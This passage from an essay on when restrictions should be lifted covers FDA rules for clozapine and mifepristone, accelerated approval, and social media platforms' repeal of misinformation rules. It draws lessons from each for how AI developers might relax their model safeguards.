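| Prostate cancer | 1.2% | 29% |

The journal version of *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. People dying of a disease with no treatment lose little by trying a useless drug compared with missing one that works. Men with prostate cancer usually have more time and more to lose from side effects.

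These results make a single threshold for every disease hard to defend, even though the exact percentages depend on the estimates of A and B, and a dying patient would weigh side effects differently from a company that fears lawsuits. They don't support making the FDA stricter or looser across the board. A single safety margin for every dangerous AI capability is also hard to defend.

### Clozapine and the weekly blood test

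Clozapine is the only drug the FDA has approved for schizophrenia that has not responded to other treatment. In the trial that led to its approval, 30% of such patients taking clozapine improved within six weeks, compared with 4% of those taking another antipsychotic.

Clozapine can cause severe neutropenia, an almost complete loss of the white blood cells that fight bacteria, which can make an ordinary infection fatal. In 1975, six months after the drug was introduced in Finland, 17 patients there developed the disorder and eight of them died, according to *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing* (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026). Several countries withdrew the drug.

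When the FDA approved clozapine in 1989, the best estimate was that 1.3% of patients would develop severe neutropenia in their first year, based on 15 cases among 1,743 US patients. Of the 112 cases that doctors worldwide had reported by the end of 1986, 35% had been fatal. The FDA therefore required a weekly white blood cell test throughout treatment and made each new supply of the drug conditional on the test.

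This strict start was sensible because the danger was lethal and fairly common, a blood test could catch it early, and nobody yet knew how the risk changed over years of treatment. The requirement also produced that knowledge, because every patient went into a registry. By 1997 the manufacturer, Novartis, had data on 96,821 US patients, some of whom it had followed for five and a half years. FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (2024) gives the rates. The last column is a calculation of how many weekly tests it took to find one case.

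| Time on clozapine | Cases per 1,000 patient-years | Weekly tests per case |
|---|---|---|
| First 6 months | 8.6 | 6,000 |
| 6 months to 2 years | 0.7 | 74,000 |
| 2 to 3.5 years | 0.4 | 130,000 |
| 3.5 to 5.5 years | 0.2 | 260,000 |

The risk never fell to the general population's rate of 3 to 7 cases per million patient-years. Novartis projected 3.6 cases per 1,000 patient-years if all testing stopped after six months. But doctors were already prescribing two other drugs with comparable or higher rates, ticlopidine and sulfasalazine, without compulsory blood tests.

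### Twenty-seven years of partial relaxation

In July 1997 the FDA presented these data to a panel of outside experts, who recommended making the tests optional after the first year. The agency instead relaxed the schedule in steps, as the table shows for a patient who takes clozapine for ten years.

| Rule | Compulsory tests in ten years |
|---|---|
| 1989: every week | 520 |
| 1997 panel's advice, not adopted: optional after the first year | 39 |
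| 1998: every two weeks after six months | 273 |
| 2005: every four weeks after the first year | 156 |
| 2025: no compulsory reporting, same tests recommended | 0 |

The FDA had some reason for caution. When it consulted its experts again in 2003, they voted to make the tests less frequent but keep them compulsory. Later studies also disagree about the risk in long-term patients. A study of 6,488 patients in the US veterans' health system found 1.9 cases per 1,000 patient-years between the fifth and eighth years, though few patients remained in the study by then. *Clozapine-Associated Neutropenia among People on Clozapine in Japan* reports only two cases in 11,361 patient-years after the second year, about a tenth of the rate in the veterans' study.

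It is also uncertain how many lives the tests saved. By 1997, only about 3% of US cases were fatal, compared with 35% of early cases worldwide. The FDA takes this as evidence that testing prevents deaths. Some of the fall must have other causes, since doctors got better at treating neutropenia and weekly tests also find mild-looking cases that would otherwise go unreported. *The time has come for revising the rules of clozapine blood monitoring*, a statement by European experts, cites an analysis of 108 studies in which severe neutropenia was equally common before and after testing began in 1990. Testing could still have prevented deaths by letting doctors stop the drug in time, even if it didn't prevent the disorder. The same analysis found that 84% of cases occurred in the first 18 weeks.

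If the tests caused the whole fall from 35% to 3%, then in the third year of treatment, when there are 0.4 cases per 1,000 patient-years, they would prevent about one death for every 7,800 patients tested for a year. But the rule can also harm patients by keeping them off the drug. In a trial of 956 patients at high risk of suicide, 24% of those on clozapine attempted suicide or needed hospital care to prevent it within two years, compared with 32% on another antipsychotic. At those rates, 1,000 such patients kept off clozapine would have about 80 more of these crises over two years. A crisis is less serious than a death, and most patients are at lower risk than those in the trial. Still, testing long-term patients could do more harm than good even if it drove few people away from the drug.

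In 2015 the FDA replaced six manufacturers' registries with a single REMS. It also loosened the medical rules, letting patients stay on clozapine with lower cell counts and setting new thresholds for people whose counts are naturally low, many of them of African descent, whom the old limits had wrongly excluded.

In August 2016 the manufacturers estimated that pharmacies would have to turn away 52% of patients if the new computer system required a current test result, often only because nobody had entered the result. The FDA decided not to enforce that requirement. After a second failed changeover in November 2021, it stopped enforcing almost all of the programme.

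### Did the rule keep patients from treatment?

In 2023, just under 148,000 Americans filled a clozapine prescription outside a hospital. Between 814,000 and 1.2 million Americans probably had schizophrenia that other drugs did not control, so at most 12% to 18% of them were getting clozapine, the only drug approved for that condition.

The REMS was only one of the reasons doctors avoided prescribing clozapine. The drug can also cause seizures, heart inflammation and blocked bowels, and many psychiatrists have little training in its use. In a survey of 196 doctors who had prescribed it, almost 60% agreed that the programme's requirements had delayed treatment, but 77% considered the blood tests medically necessary. About two thirds thought the benefits of the testing rule outweighed its drawbacks. The survey probably understates the burden, because it left out doctors whom the paperwork had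 deterred from prescribing clozapine at all.

*Non-prescribing of clozapine for outpatients with schizophrenia in real-world settings* comes closer to those missing cases, with 39 patients who qualified for clozapine but had never taken it. The reason their psychiatrists mentioned most often was that the patient would probably not comply with the blood tests. But when asked for the most important reason, they usually chose the patient's stability or the severity of the illness. So the tests discouraged treatment, but removing them would not have put most of these patients on clozapine.

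### The 2024 vote and the end of the programme

In November 2024 the FDA asked a new panel whether the REMS was still necessary. The panel voted 14 to 1 against requiring test results to be reported and 14 to 1 against compulsory training, according to FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024). Most members expected doctors to keep testing without being required to, as they do with other dangerous drugs. Some thought a few doctors would test less, but considered a missed test less harmful than untreated schizophrenia. The member who wanted to keep the reporting rule suggested limiting it to the first 18 weeks, when the risk is highest.

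The evidence on voluntary testing was weaker than the vote suggests. In two studies of insurance records, new patients had medians of 2.1 and 3.1 tests a month in their first six months, instead of the recommended four. The FDA admitted that it could not tell how much the REMS had contributed to testing. But deaths were very rare even with this incomplete testing. There were two among the 6,488 veterans during the first course of treatment.

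The FDA announced on 24 February 2025 that it no longer expected anyone to take part in the clozapine programme, and it formally removed the programme on 13 June (FDA, *Information on Clozapine*, 2025). It still recommends the same blood tests, so it relaxed only their enforcement.

The delay between adequate evidence and relaxation was different for long-term and new patients. For patients past their first year, the data and expert advice were available in July 1997, more than 27 years before the rule ended. For the first few months of treatment, the FDA needed to know whether doctors would test patients without being required to. It assembled that evidence only for the 2024 meeting, and acted on it in three months. *Clozapine and Regulatory Inertia* treats the programme as a case study in inertia. That seems right about long-term patients, though the changes in 1998 and 2005 had already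 removed 70% of the compulsory tests in the ten-year example. For new patients, the bigger failure was that nobody had tried to collect the missing evidence earlier.

The pandemic provided some unplanned evidence on less frequent testing. The FDA let doctors skip tests from March 2020, and some clinics moved stable patients from monthly tests to one every three months. *Discontinuation of the Clozapine Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* cites a large study in which testing every three months after the first year brought no extra risk.

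Only limited data have appeared since the programme ended. Preusch and colleagues followed 201,335 US adults with schizophrenia or a related disorder from January 2024 to May 2026. The average rate of new clozapine prescriptions rose from 9.9 to 15.0 per 10,000 patient-months, climbing steadily after March 2025 without a sudden jump. Yet the number of new prescriptions fell from 154 a month to 140. The rate rose only because the number of patients in the database who could start the drug fell faster, by about 40% on these figures. If the patients who remained were those in closest contact with their hospitals, the rate would have risen without any change in doctors' behaviour. The study did not count cases of neutropenia, so it can't show whether ending the programme was safe.

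### Mifepristone since 2000

Mifepristone ends an early pregnancy when a patient takes it with a second drug, misoprostol. The FDA approved mifepristone in 2000 with limits on who could supply it and where, and has since relaxed these limits several times.

| Year | Rules |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Use up to 49 days of pregnancy. Doctors supervise it, patients make three visits and receive the drug in person |
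| 2016 | Use up to 70 days, at a lower dose. One visit. Nurses and other qualified clinicians may prescribe. Prescribers have to report only deaths, not other serious complications |
| 2021 | The FDA stops enforcing in-person dispensing during the pandemic, and in December decides to drop the rule |
| 2023 | The FDA formally removes the rule. Certified pharmacies may supply the drug, including by post |

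Prescribers still need certification, and patients still sign a form about the risks, but the form may achieve little. RAPS's *Mifepristone study highlights need for more transparency, data collection* reports a randomised trial in which patients who had read and signed the form knew no more about medication abortion than patients who had not yet seen it.

The FDA based its 2016 changes to mifepristone's restrictions on published studies and more than 15 years of US use. Its reviewers found that serious complications were very rare, with rates for individual complications generally far below 0.1%. The later decision to drop the in-person dispensing requirement drew on evidence from the pandemic. A federal court suspended the requirement in July 2020, the Supreme Court reinstated it in January 2021, and the FDA stopped enforcing it that April. The agency examined the complications reported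 in this period and found no sign that the lack of an in-person visit had contributed to them.

Britain had made a similar change. Abigail Aiken and colleagues compared about 52,000 patients in England and Wales before and after it. Serious complications affected 0.04% of patients when everyone attended in person and 0.02% after clinics began treating most patients remotely. These rates are good evidence against a large increase in risk, at least in a well-organised national service, but the difference is too small to show that remote care is safer.

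### The dispute over mifepristone's safety

Opponents of the changes argue that an in-person visit helps clinicians date the pregnancy and check whether it is outside the womb. Mifepristone does not end a pregnancy outside the womb, which can kill the patient. Supporters reply that clinicians can ask about dates and warning signs remotely and order a scan for patients who need one.

Opponents also point to a weakness in the US data. In 2016 the FDA stopped requiring prescribers to report complications other than deaths, and in 2021 it took the small number of reports as reassuring. A federal appeals court criticised this reasoning in 2023 and found that the agency had not properly studied the combined effect of the 2016 changes. The FDA replies that it already had many years of reports under the stricter rule, and that manufacturers must still report the complications they learn of, as with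 other drugs.

In 2025 the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative research group that opposes abortion, published an analysis of insurance claims for about 865,000 mifepristone abortions. It reported that 10.9% of patients had a serious adverse event within 45 days, compared with less than 0.5% on the drug's label. Critics objected that the group had not identified its database and had counted emergency visits and follow-up procedures that may not involve serious harm. The two figures count different things, so their ratio doesn't show how much the label understates the risk. But insurance claims can reveal complications that voluntary reports miss, so an analysis with open data and the label's definitions would be useful.

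The courts have not settled the question either. In April 2023 a federal judge in Texas suspended mifepristone's approval, but the Supreme Court kept the drug available during the appeal. In June 2024 the Court rejected the challenge without ruling on the safety evidence, because the doctors and groups who had sued had not shown that the FDA's decisions injured them.

Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has since ordered the FDA to review the drug again. *FDA says its safety review of abortion pill will continue* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the agency expected to complete a safety study by mid-December 2026 and a report by March 2027, and would then decide whether to impose new limits. The review includes the rules on remote dispensing, according to Law360's *FDA Expects Mifepristone Safety Review Results By March*. Abortion opponents, who wanted faster action, called the plan insufficient,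 according to the headline of The Tablet's *FDA Expects To Draft Mifepristone Safety Review Next Year* (2026).

Louisiana is suing the FDA, arguing that mailed pills undermine the state's abortion ban. In September 2026, appeals judges questioned whether the state had the right to sue. Whatever they decide, a Supreme Court order keeps the current rules in place until the justices have considered the case again.

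Patients, doctors and regulators all wanted clozapine to be available, but disagreed about how to get the most benefit from it. Many people who argue about mifepristone disagree about abortion itself, and data on complication rates will not resolve that disagreement. A decision to relax restrictions can therefore still be challenged years later, even though the drug has not changed.

### Accelerated approval, the opposite order

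Under accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992, a company can sell a drug for some serious diseases based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or better.

Accelerated approval has a mixed record. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff studied cancer drugs that received it from 2013 to 2017. Confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit for 20 of the 46 approved uses with more than five years of follow-up. The FDA had given regular approval to 29 of the 46, sometimes based on another early sign of benefit.

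Withdrawing a drug that fails can also take years. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, which was supposed to prevent premature birth. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. By then Congress had given the agency power to require that a confirmatory trial start before approval. Launching with few restrictions and tightening them later therefore also depends on a version of the third premise, because someone has to finish the study and act on a bad result.

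### What carries over to AI

Clozapine was the same molecule in 2025 as in 1989, so data from the 1990s still applied. But Fable 5 was Anthropic's newest public model for only twelve weeks, and almost nobody would still be using it by the end of a study as long as the clozapine registry. Developers therefore need evidence they can renew quickly, such as an uplift test they rerun on each new model.

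The FDA could also measure how often clozapine caused harm, because it knew how many people took the drug and a blood test showed who had the disorder. An AI developer knows how many requests it answers but seldom learns what users do with the answers, and people who misuse them have reason to hide it. Attackers will also try whatever a developer has just unblocked, whereas changing a testing schedule has no effect on a patient's bone marrow. A low rate of harm under the old rule is therefore weaker evidence about the new rule for AI than it was for clozapine.

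The argument for looser trials in pancreatic cancer applies only partly to AI models. In those trials, the patients who would take the risk are also the ones who hope to benefit. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, the victims never agreed to the risk, so a user's willingness to accept it is no reason to relax the model's safeguards.

The clozapine schedule is a better example to follow. The FDA kept weekly blood tests for the first six months, when most cases occur, and removed most of the later tests. In September 2026, Anthropic similarly unblocked searches for flaws in source code but kept blocking the writing of exploits.

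When the FDA relaxed the reporting rule for mifepristone along with the other restrictions, it lost data it could have used to answer its critics. Anthropic risked the same problem in September, when it loosened its cybersecurity limits and, on the same day, let eligible customers stop storing data with it. A developer that expects a dispute about whether relaxing a safeguard was safe should keep collecting the relevant data for some time afterwards.

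For both drugs, some of the most useful evidence came from the COVID-19 pandemic, which interrupted the rules. An AI developer could gather similar evidence deliberately by lifting a block for a small random share of accounts and comparing reports of misuse with those from everyone else. This experiment would miss undetected harm, and it would be reckless for pathogen design. For routine security work, the experiment could produce in weeks the kind of comparison that the FDA lacked for decades.

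## Misinformation rules on social media and their repeal

The FDA took decades to lift its limits on clozapine, but a company can drop its own rules in a day. From 2020, YouTube, Twitter and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed false claims about Covid-19 and elections that they would once have left up. By January 2025 all three had repealed or cut back their rules on such claims, and most of the rules were gone. Like AI developers, the companies wrote their own rules and relied heavily on classifiers to enforce them.

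| Rule | Began | End condition | Ended | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter: false claims about the 2020 election | 2020 | End of the election period | March 2021 | The election was over |
| Twitter: false claims about Covid-19 | 2020 | None | November 2022 | None |
| YouTube: false claims of fraud in past US presidential elections | December 2020 | None | June 2023 | Removals might limit political speech without reducing harm |
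| Meta: false claims about Covid-19 | January 2020 | End of the public health emergency | June 2023, in most countries | The global emergency had ended |
| YouTube: false claims about Covid-19 | 2020 | None | 2024 | General rules on medical misinformation remained |
| Meta: fact-checking in the United States | 2016 | None | Announced January 2025 | Too many mistakes and too much censorship |

### Covid-19 claims on Facebook

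Before the pandemic, Meta removed misinformation only when local partners warned that a particular post could contribute to imminent physical harm. In January 2020 it began removing whole categories of false claims worldwide, as its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg (2022), explained in *Meta Asks Oversight Board to Advise on COVID-19 Misinformation Policies*. The list grew to about 80 claims, including that vaccines cause magnetism and that hospitals kill patients to sell their organs. The rule applied only during a public health emergency, and only to claims that health authorities considered false and likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm.

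The Oversight Board's *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation* reports that Meta removed 27 million pieces of content between March 2020 and July 2022 and restored 1.3 million of them, almost 5%, on appeal. The share removed by mistake was probably higher, because not everyone appeals and Meta reviewed appeals only when it had capacity.

The list itself also contained errors. Meta had to change its position on at least two claims, one about the virus's death rate and one about its origin. In May 2021, it stopped removing posts claiming that the virus was man-made. A perfectly accurate classifier would not have prevented this kind of error, because it would still have enforced the mistaken rule.

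In July 2022 Meta asked its Oversight Board, an independent body it had set up to review its moderation, whether it should keep removing these claims. Meta said that reliable information had become easier to find, that vaccines and milder variants had made the disease less deadly, and that some health authorities believed their regions were entering a less severe phase. In the worked example's terms, H had fallen. Meta's alternatives to removal were to show the posts to fewer people, send them to fact-checkers, or add labels linking to official information.

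The Board answered nine months later, in April 2023. It told Meta to keep removing the claims as long as the World Health Organization (WHO) maintained its declaration of a global emergency. Meta had insisted on a single worldwide policy, and the Board did not want to expose people in poorer countries to the claims. By Meta's figures, only 13% of people there had received a vaccine dose. But the Board also wrote that such exceptional measures "must be temporary", and told Meta to start reviewing the 80 claims regularly. Meta had not gone back to the health authorities to ask whether they still considered the claims false and dangerous.

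The WHO ended the emergency on 5 May, about two weeks after the Board's answer, and Meta dropped the worldwide rule on 16 June. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on the Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation* explains that the rule's criteria no longer applied, so the company would not review the claims one by one. In countries that still had a national emergency, Meta would keep removing the claims, but only when someone brought a post to its attention. It had earlier told the Board that enforcing different rules in different countries was not feasible at scale.

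The end condition worked, in that Meta lifted the restriction within six weeks of the emergency's end. The WHO decided when the emergency was over, so it was hard to accuse Meta of choosing the date for political reasons. But the condition treated all 80 claims alike, though some were probably still dangerous in June and others could have come off the list much earlier. And while the end of the emergency showed that the disease had become less threatening, it didn't show whether removing posts had ever protected anyone.

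Meta had much better evidence about its labels. It ran a worldwide experiment in which one group of users saw the usual Covid-19 labels, a second saw each label at most once every three days, a third saw each at most once every 30 days, and a fourth saw none. Misinformation was not significantly more common in the groups with fewer or no labels, and the 30-day group clicked through to official information most often. In December 2022 Meta limited each label to once every 30 days, and it later stopped using them.

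The evidence on removals was weaker. Experts told the Board that misinformation on Meta's platforms had fallen substantially after removals began, but complained that they had too little access to the company's data to establish what its measures had achieved.

### Twitter's change of owner

In January 2022 Twitter told CNN that it had stopped enforcing its rule on the 2020 election in March 2021, because the rule was meant for the period around an election. This was a reasonable reason to end the rule, but for ten months few people outside the company knew that Twitter had done so.

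Twitter repealed its Covid-19 rule much more abruptly. It had suspended more than 11,000 accounts and removed almost 100,000 posts under the rule. Elon Musk completed his purchase of the company on 27 October 2022, and Twitter stopped enforcing the rule on 23 November. It announced this in a short note on its website, without giving a reason. On 24 November, Musk promised an amnesty for most suspended accounts, after 72% of voters in his online poll had supported one.

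The WHO's emergency continued for more than five months after the repeal, and Twitter cited no new evidence about the pandemic or the effects of its rule. Musk had long criticised both pandemic restrictions and Twitter's moderation, so the change of owner is by far the best explanation.

### YouTube's election rule and its banned accounts

YouTube introduced its rule in December 2020, after the deadline for states to settle disputes over their presidential results. It removed tens of thousands of videos before ending the rule on 2 June 2023. YouTube said in *An update on our approach to US election misinformation* that removing these videos curbed some misinformation but could also limit political speech "without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence or other real-world harm". It still banned attempts to mislead people about when, where or how to vote.

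YouTube published no figures to support this judgement. It is plausible for claims about the 2020 election, because the vote count that rioters disrupted at the US Capitol in January 2021 was over by 2023. But the next presidential campaign had begun, and Donald Trump was still claiming that he had won in 2020, so similar claims could again lead to violence after the next election. YouTube was also under political pressure. In February 2023 the House Judiciary Committee, newly under Republican control, had subpoenaed YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, over its moderation decisions.

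Meta relaxed its election rules with less publicity. After the Capitol riot, it removed posts with the slogan "stop the steal". In November 2023, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta now accepted advertisements calling the 2020 election rigged.

Creators banned under YouTube's rule stayed banned after the rule ended. Alphabet did not offer a way back until September 2025, more than two years later, when it wrote a letter responding to the committee's subpoenas. The offer covered creators whose channels it had terminated for repeatedly breaking Covid-19 and election rules that no longer existed. In the letter, quoted by CBS News, Alphabet promised free expression "no matter the political atmosphere". *Google vows to restore YouTube content creators banned over political speech* (Washington Examiner, 2025) reports that Alphabet also said the Biden administration had pressed it to remove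 content.

An AI developer could easily make the same omission. If it suspends accounts for requests that it later permits, those accounts will stay suspended after the classifier is relaxed unless someone also reviews the suspensions.

### Meta's overhaul of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, 13 days before Trump returned to office, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced much broader changes. Meta would end its work with independent fact-checkers in the United States and let users add notes to misleading posts instead. Axios' *Meta eliminating fact-checking to combat "censorship"* (2025) reports that Meta would also lift some restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender, recommend more political content, and move its US content review team from California to Texas. Its automatic filters would look only for illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child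 sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. For lesser violations, Meta would generally act only after a user reported the post.

In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of pieces of content a day. It justified relaxing enforcement by estimating that one or two in every ten of those removals might have been mistakes. Zuckerberg admitted that users would probably see more "bad stuff" as a result, according to Christian Daily's *Meta to remove 'biased' fact-checking with new user-based moderation system*.

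In the overhaul, Meta changed both what it forbade and how it enforced its remaining rules. *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) explains that Meta switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, improved others, and required more confidence before removing anything. Requiring more confidence reduces mistaken removals but also lets more violations through, because it raises the threshold for removal without improving detection. Meta kept the stricter enforcement for teenagers.

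Meta's later reports cover both kinds of error. Precision is the share of removals that were correct. The last column shows violent and graphic content as a share of everything people viewed on Facebook.

| Period | Mistaken removals | Violent and graphic content |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 10–20% of removals | 0.06–0.07% |
| Early 2025 | US mistakes cut by half | About 0.09% |
| Mid-2025 | US mistakes cut by more than 75% | Increased |
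| Third quarter of 2025 | Precision above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | About the same, apart from a brief fault | 0.15–0.16% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Precision about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% |

Part of the 75% fall in mistakes must come from Meta removing less content rather than from better accuracy, an objection that SMEX, a digital rights group, made to the first report. Suppose Meta used to remove 100 posts, 15 of them wrongly. If it now removes 50, with the 9% error rate of mid-2026, it makes between four and five mistakes, which is 70% fewer. Most of that drop comes from removing half as many posts, and less than a third from better accuracy.

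Each report described the amount of violating content as largely stable, with a few exceptions. But the exceptions for violent content added up, and its share of Facebook views roughly tripled in a year and a half, from about one in 1,500 to one in 500. Readers who compared each report only with the previous one could miss this increase, just as OpenAI could underestimate the total change when it compared each GPT-2 model with the one before it.

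Relaxed enforcement caused some of this increase. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's rise to the changes made to reduce mistakes. Meta then took steps to limit the rise. It attributed later increases to new training for the reviewers who label its samples and, in 2026, to real-world events. It also planned to start using AI to measure violations in 2026, so the first and last figures may not be fully comparable. Harassment rose much less at first, from 0.06–0.07% of Facebook views to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025.

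Nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the drop to language models that caught what older systems had missed. Overall precision stayed at about 91%. This suggests that Meta could have corrected some of its excesses with better tools, though such tools were less capable in January 2025.

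None of these figures measures how misinformation changed after US fact-checking ended. The reports' main findings are about harassment, violence and nudity, which fact-checkers had not handled.

### What outside researchers found

Outsiders can study this kind of relaxation more easily than a change to an AI model, because many posts are public and chatbot conversations are private. The largest study came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which campaigns for stricter moderation. CCDH collected nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 50 Republican and 50 Democratic members of the House of Representatives in the six months before and after the change, and used two OpenAI models to sort them.

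Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026) reports that abusive comments tripled and violent threats quadrupled. But the total number of comments also grew, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. The last two columns below show rates calculated from these totals.

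| Type of comment | Number before | Number after | Per 10,000 comments before | Per 10,000 comments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8.2 | 13.6 |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 | 31.4 | 53.6 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71.4 | 71.3 |
| All abusive comments | 24,000 | 78,000 | 109 | 139 |

So threats and hateful comments rose by about two thirds as a share of the total, while the share of bullying did not change. These shares are a better measure of moderation, but the number of threats matters more to a politician who receives them.

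CCDH's study had no comparison group, and a new president took office just after the change. Meta had also begun recommending more political posts, which could have brought lawmakers more hostile readers even if enforcement had stayed the same. The study shows that abuse increased, but not how much of the increase came from weaker enforcement.

The AI models' accuracy of about 79% is another weakness. That figure probably means people agreed with 79% of the labels they checked, not that the models mislabelled a fifth of all comments, because then they would almost certainly have classified far more than 1% as abusive. The before-and-after comparison holds if the models made similar errors in both periods. Meta questioned the conclusions and said its own data showed that hate speech remained stable throughout 2025.

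Growth in comments also complicates a smaller study. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL, 2025) tracked comments to the 30 Jewish members of Congress with Facebook accounts. The Jerusalem Post reports that antisemitic comments rose from an average of 6.5 a day before 4 February to nearly 30 a day afterwards. Meta told JNS that the ADL had itself reported a fall in the rate of such comments. If so, total comments grew even faster than antisemitic ones. Meta also said that the old rules would have allowed all but one of the examples in the report.

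Randomised trials avoid these problems. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two, with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. In these trials, filtering changed how visible offensive content was but not how users behaved. If this also holds on Facebook, weaker filters mainly expose people to abuse that others would have written anyway. Meta could have tested this by first relaxing enforcement for a random group of users.

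### Was the emergency over, or had the politics changed?

One explanation for the repeals is that the platforms adopted overly strict rules in an emergency and relaxed them once it had passed. This fits Meta's Covid-19 rule, which ended soon after the WHO declared the emergency over, and Twitter's election rule, which lapsed before Elon Musk bought the company. It partly fits YouTube's election rule.

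The other explanation is that owners and politicians determined the timing, and evidence had little to do with it. This fits the repeal of Twitter's Covid-19 rule best. It also fits the date of Meta's overhaul, since a high error rate would have justified the change at any time. *Meta to End Fact-Checking Program in Shift Ahead of Trump Term* (Isaac and Schleifer, 2025) reported that Meta's executives had been trying to repair their relations with conservatives since the election. Zuckerberg cited the political environment after Trump's victory, according to *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact* (Sanders and Catalanello, 2025).

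Meta has moved more slowly in Europe, where it faces stricter laws on harmful content. In its report on its European practices (2026), which covers the second half of 2025, Meta said that, in line with the January announcements, it was still evaluating whether those existing practices applied to its products. Zuckerberg complained mainly about bias among American fact-checkers, which could justify some difference. But automated filters make mistakes in Europe too, so local law and politics probably explain much of the slower pace.

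Still, the old enforcement needed correcting whatever Meta's motive, because by the company's estimate at least one removal in ten may have been a mistake. Political pressure had also helped to make the rules strict. In August 2024 Zuckerberg wrote to the House Judiciary Committee that Biden officials had repeatedly pressed Meta to remove Covid-19 content, though he said the decisions had been Meta's own. The best account of the overhaul is that evidence of mistakes gave Meta a good reason to relax its rules, and the election determined when it acted.

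These cases count against the strongest version of the ratchet, because companies did lift rules that had no end condition or sunset clause. But they did so abruptly and in bulk. Twitter dropped its whole Covid-19 rule in one day, and Meta changed its rules, filters, fact-checking and recommendations together, so nobody can say which of Meta's changes increased abuse or which it should reverse. An AI developer that relaxed its cybersecurity and biology limits in one update under political pressure would have the same difficulty, with more at stake.

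### Losing trust in both directions

By enforcing strict rules, the platforms lost the trust of people whose posts or accounts they removed, many of them conservatives. In a 2025 letter, more than two years after YouTube ended its election rule, Alphabet assured conservatives that it valued their voices.

Relaxing the rules alienated other users. UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms* (2025) describes a survey by three advocacy groups of 7,000 active users, mostly women and LGBTQ people. According to 404 Media, more than 90% felt less protected from harmful content, and 66% said they had seen such content. The respondents did not represent Meta's users as a whole, and the survey had no figures from before the change. It is still good evidence that many people in the groups most exposed to abuse saw the old rules as protection.

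The worked example leaves out any harm from lifting a restriction, but these reactions suggest that there is some. Users who relied on a safeguard may leave when the developer relaxes it, and an abrupt change around an election gives them reason to doubt the developer's motives. With the example's numbers, 33 months remain after the evidence arrives, so keeping a needless restriction would be justified only if the lost trust did more harm than 33 months of over-blocking.

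## Why restrictions persist and what evidence can lift them

A restriction can last far too long or end before anyone has gathered the evidence, depending on what the people in charge stand to gain or lose. The FDA kept requiring blood tests for long-term clozapine patients for more than 27 years after its advisers recommended making them optional, while Meta dropped many of its moderation rules in a day.

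### How a ratchet works

The economist Robert Higgs described the ratchet in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of how the US government grew. The government took on new powers in each major crisis, such as a world war or the Great Depression, and afterwards gave up only some of them. Emergency agencies had acquired staff and clients who wanted them to continue, courts had approved powers that later governments could reuse, and the public had got used to them. For example, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 for the First World War, and President Roosevelt used it in 1933 to close the country's banks.

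Higgs also argued that governments in an emergency prefer orders to taxes, because the cost of obeying an order doesn't appear in any budget. Similarly, when a blocked request loses a biologist an afternoon of work, that loss doesn't appear in the developer's accounts.

*The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), by the political scientist Kent Weaver, explains why officials leave such rules alone. Weaver argued that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size, so politicians often care more about avoiding blame than earning credit. If an AI company unblocks exploit writing and a criminal then uses its model to attack a hospital, journalists can name the company, the date of the change and perhaps the executive who approved it. Keeping the block may also harm a hospital by delaying its security team's discovery of a flaw by a month, but nobody will trace that harm to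 the company's classifier.

The worked example from the start shows how far this shifts a decision. After three months, 33 months remain. Over-blocking loses 1 a month and a dangerous capability would do harm of 500, so lifting the restriction gains 33 if the capability is harmless and loses 500 if it is dangerous. Someone who counts both the gain and the loss in full should lift it once the chance of danger is below 33/533, or about 6.2%. The other rows in the table use invented shares.

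| Who decides | Share of the benefit counted | Share of the harm counted | Lifts the restriction when the chance of danger is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts everything | All | All | 6.2% |
| An official who fears blame | A tenth | All | 0.7% |
| A company that needs the sales | All | A fifth | 25% |

The official waits for evidence about nine times as strong as necessary. The company lifts the restriction while the probability of danger is still four times the acceptable level, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Most AI developers probably feel pressure both to wait too long and to lift restrictions too early.

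### Staff, contracts and official expectations

A safeguard also becomes harder to remove once organisations build contracts and procedures around it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that more than 100 customers and three cloud companies helped develop Anthropic's new monitoring system for businesses, which Anthropic will support on seven products. Once customers have built the system into their contracts and security reviews, Anthropic can't remove it just by changing a setting. That may be a good thing here, because a developer that can monitor misuse has less need to block requests.

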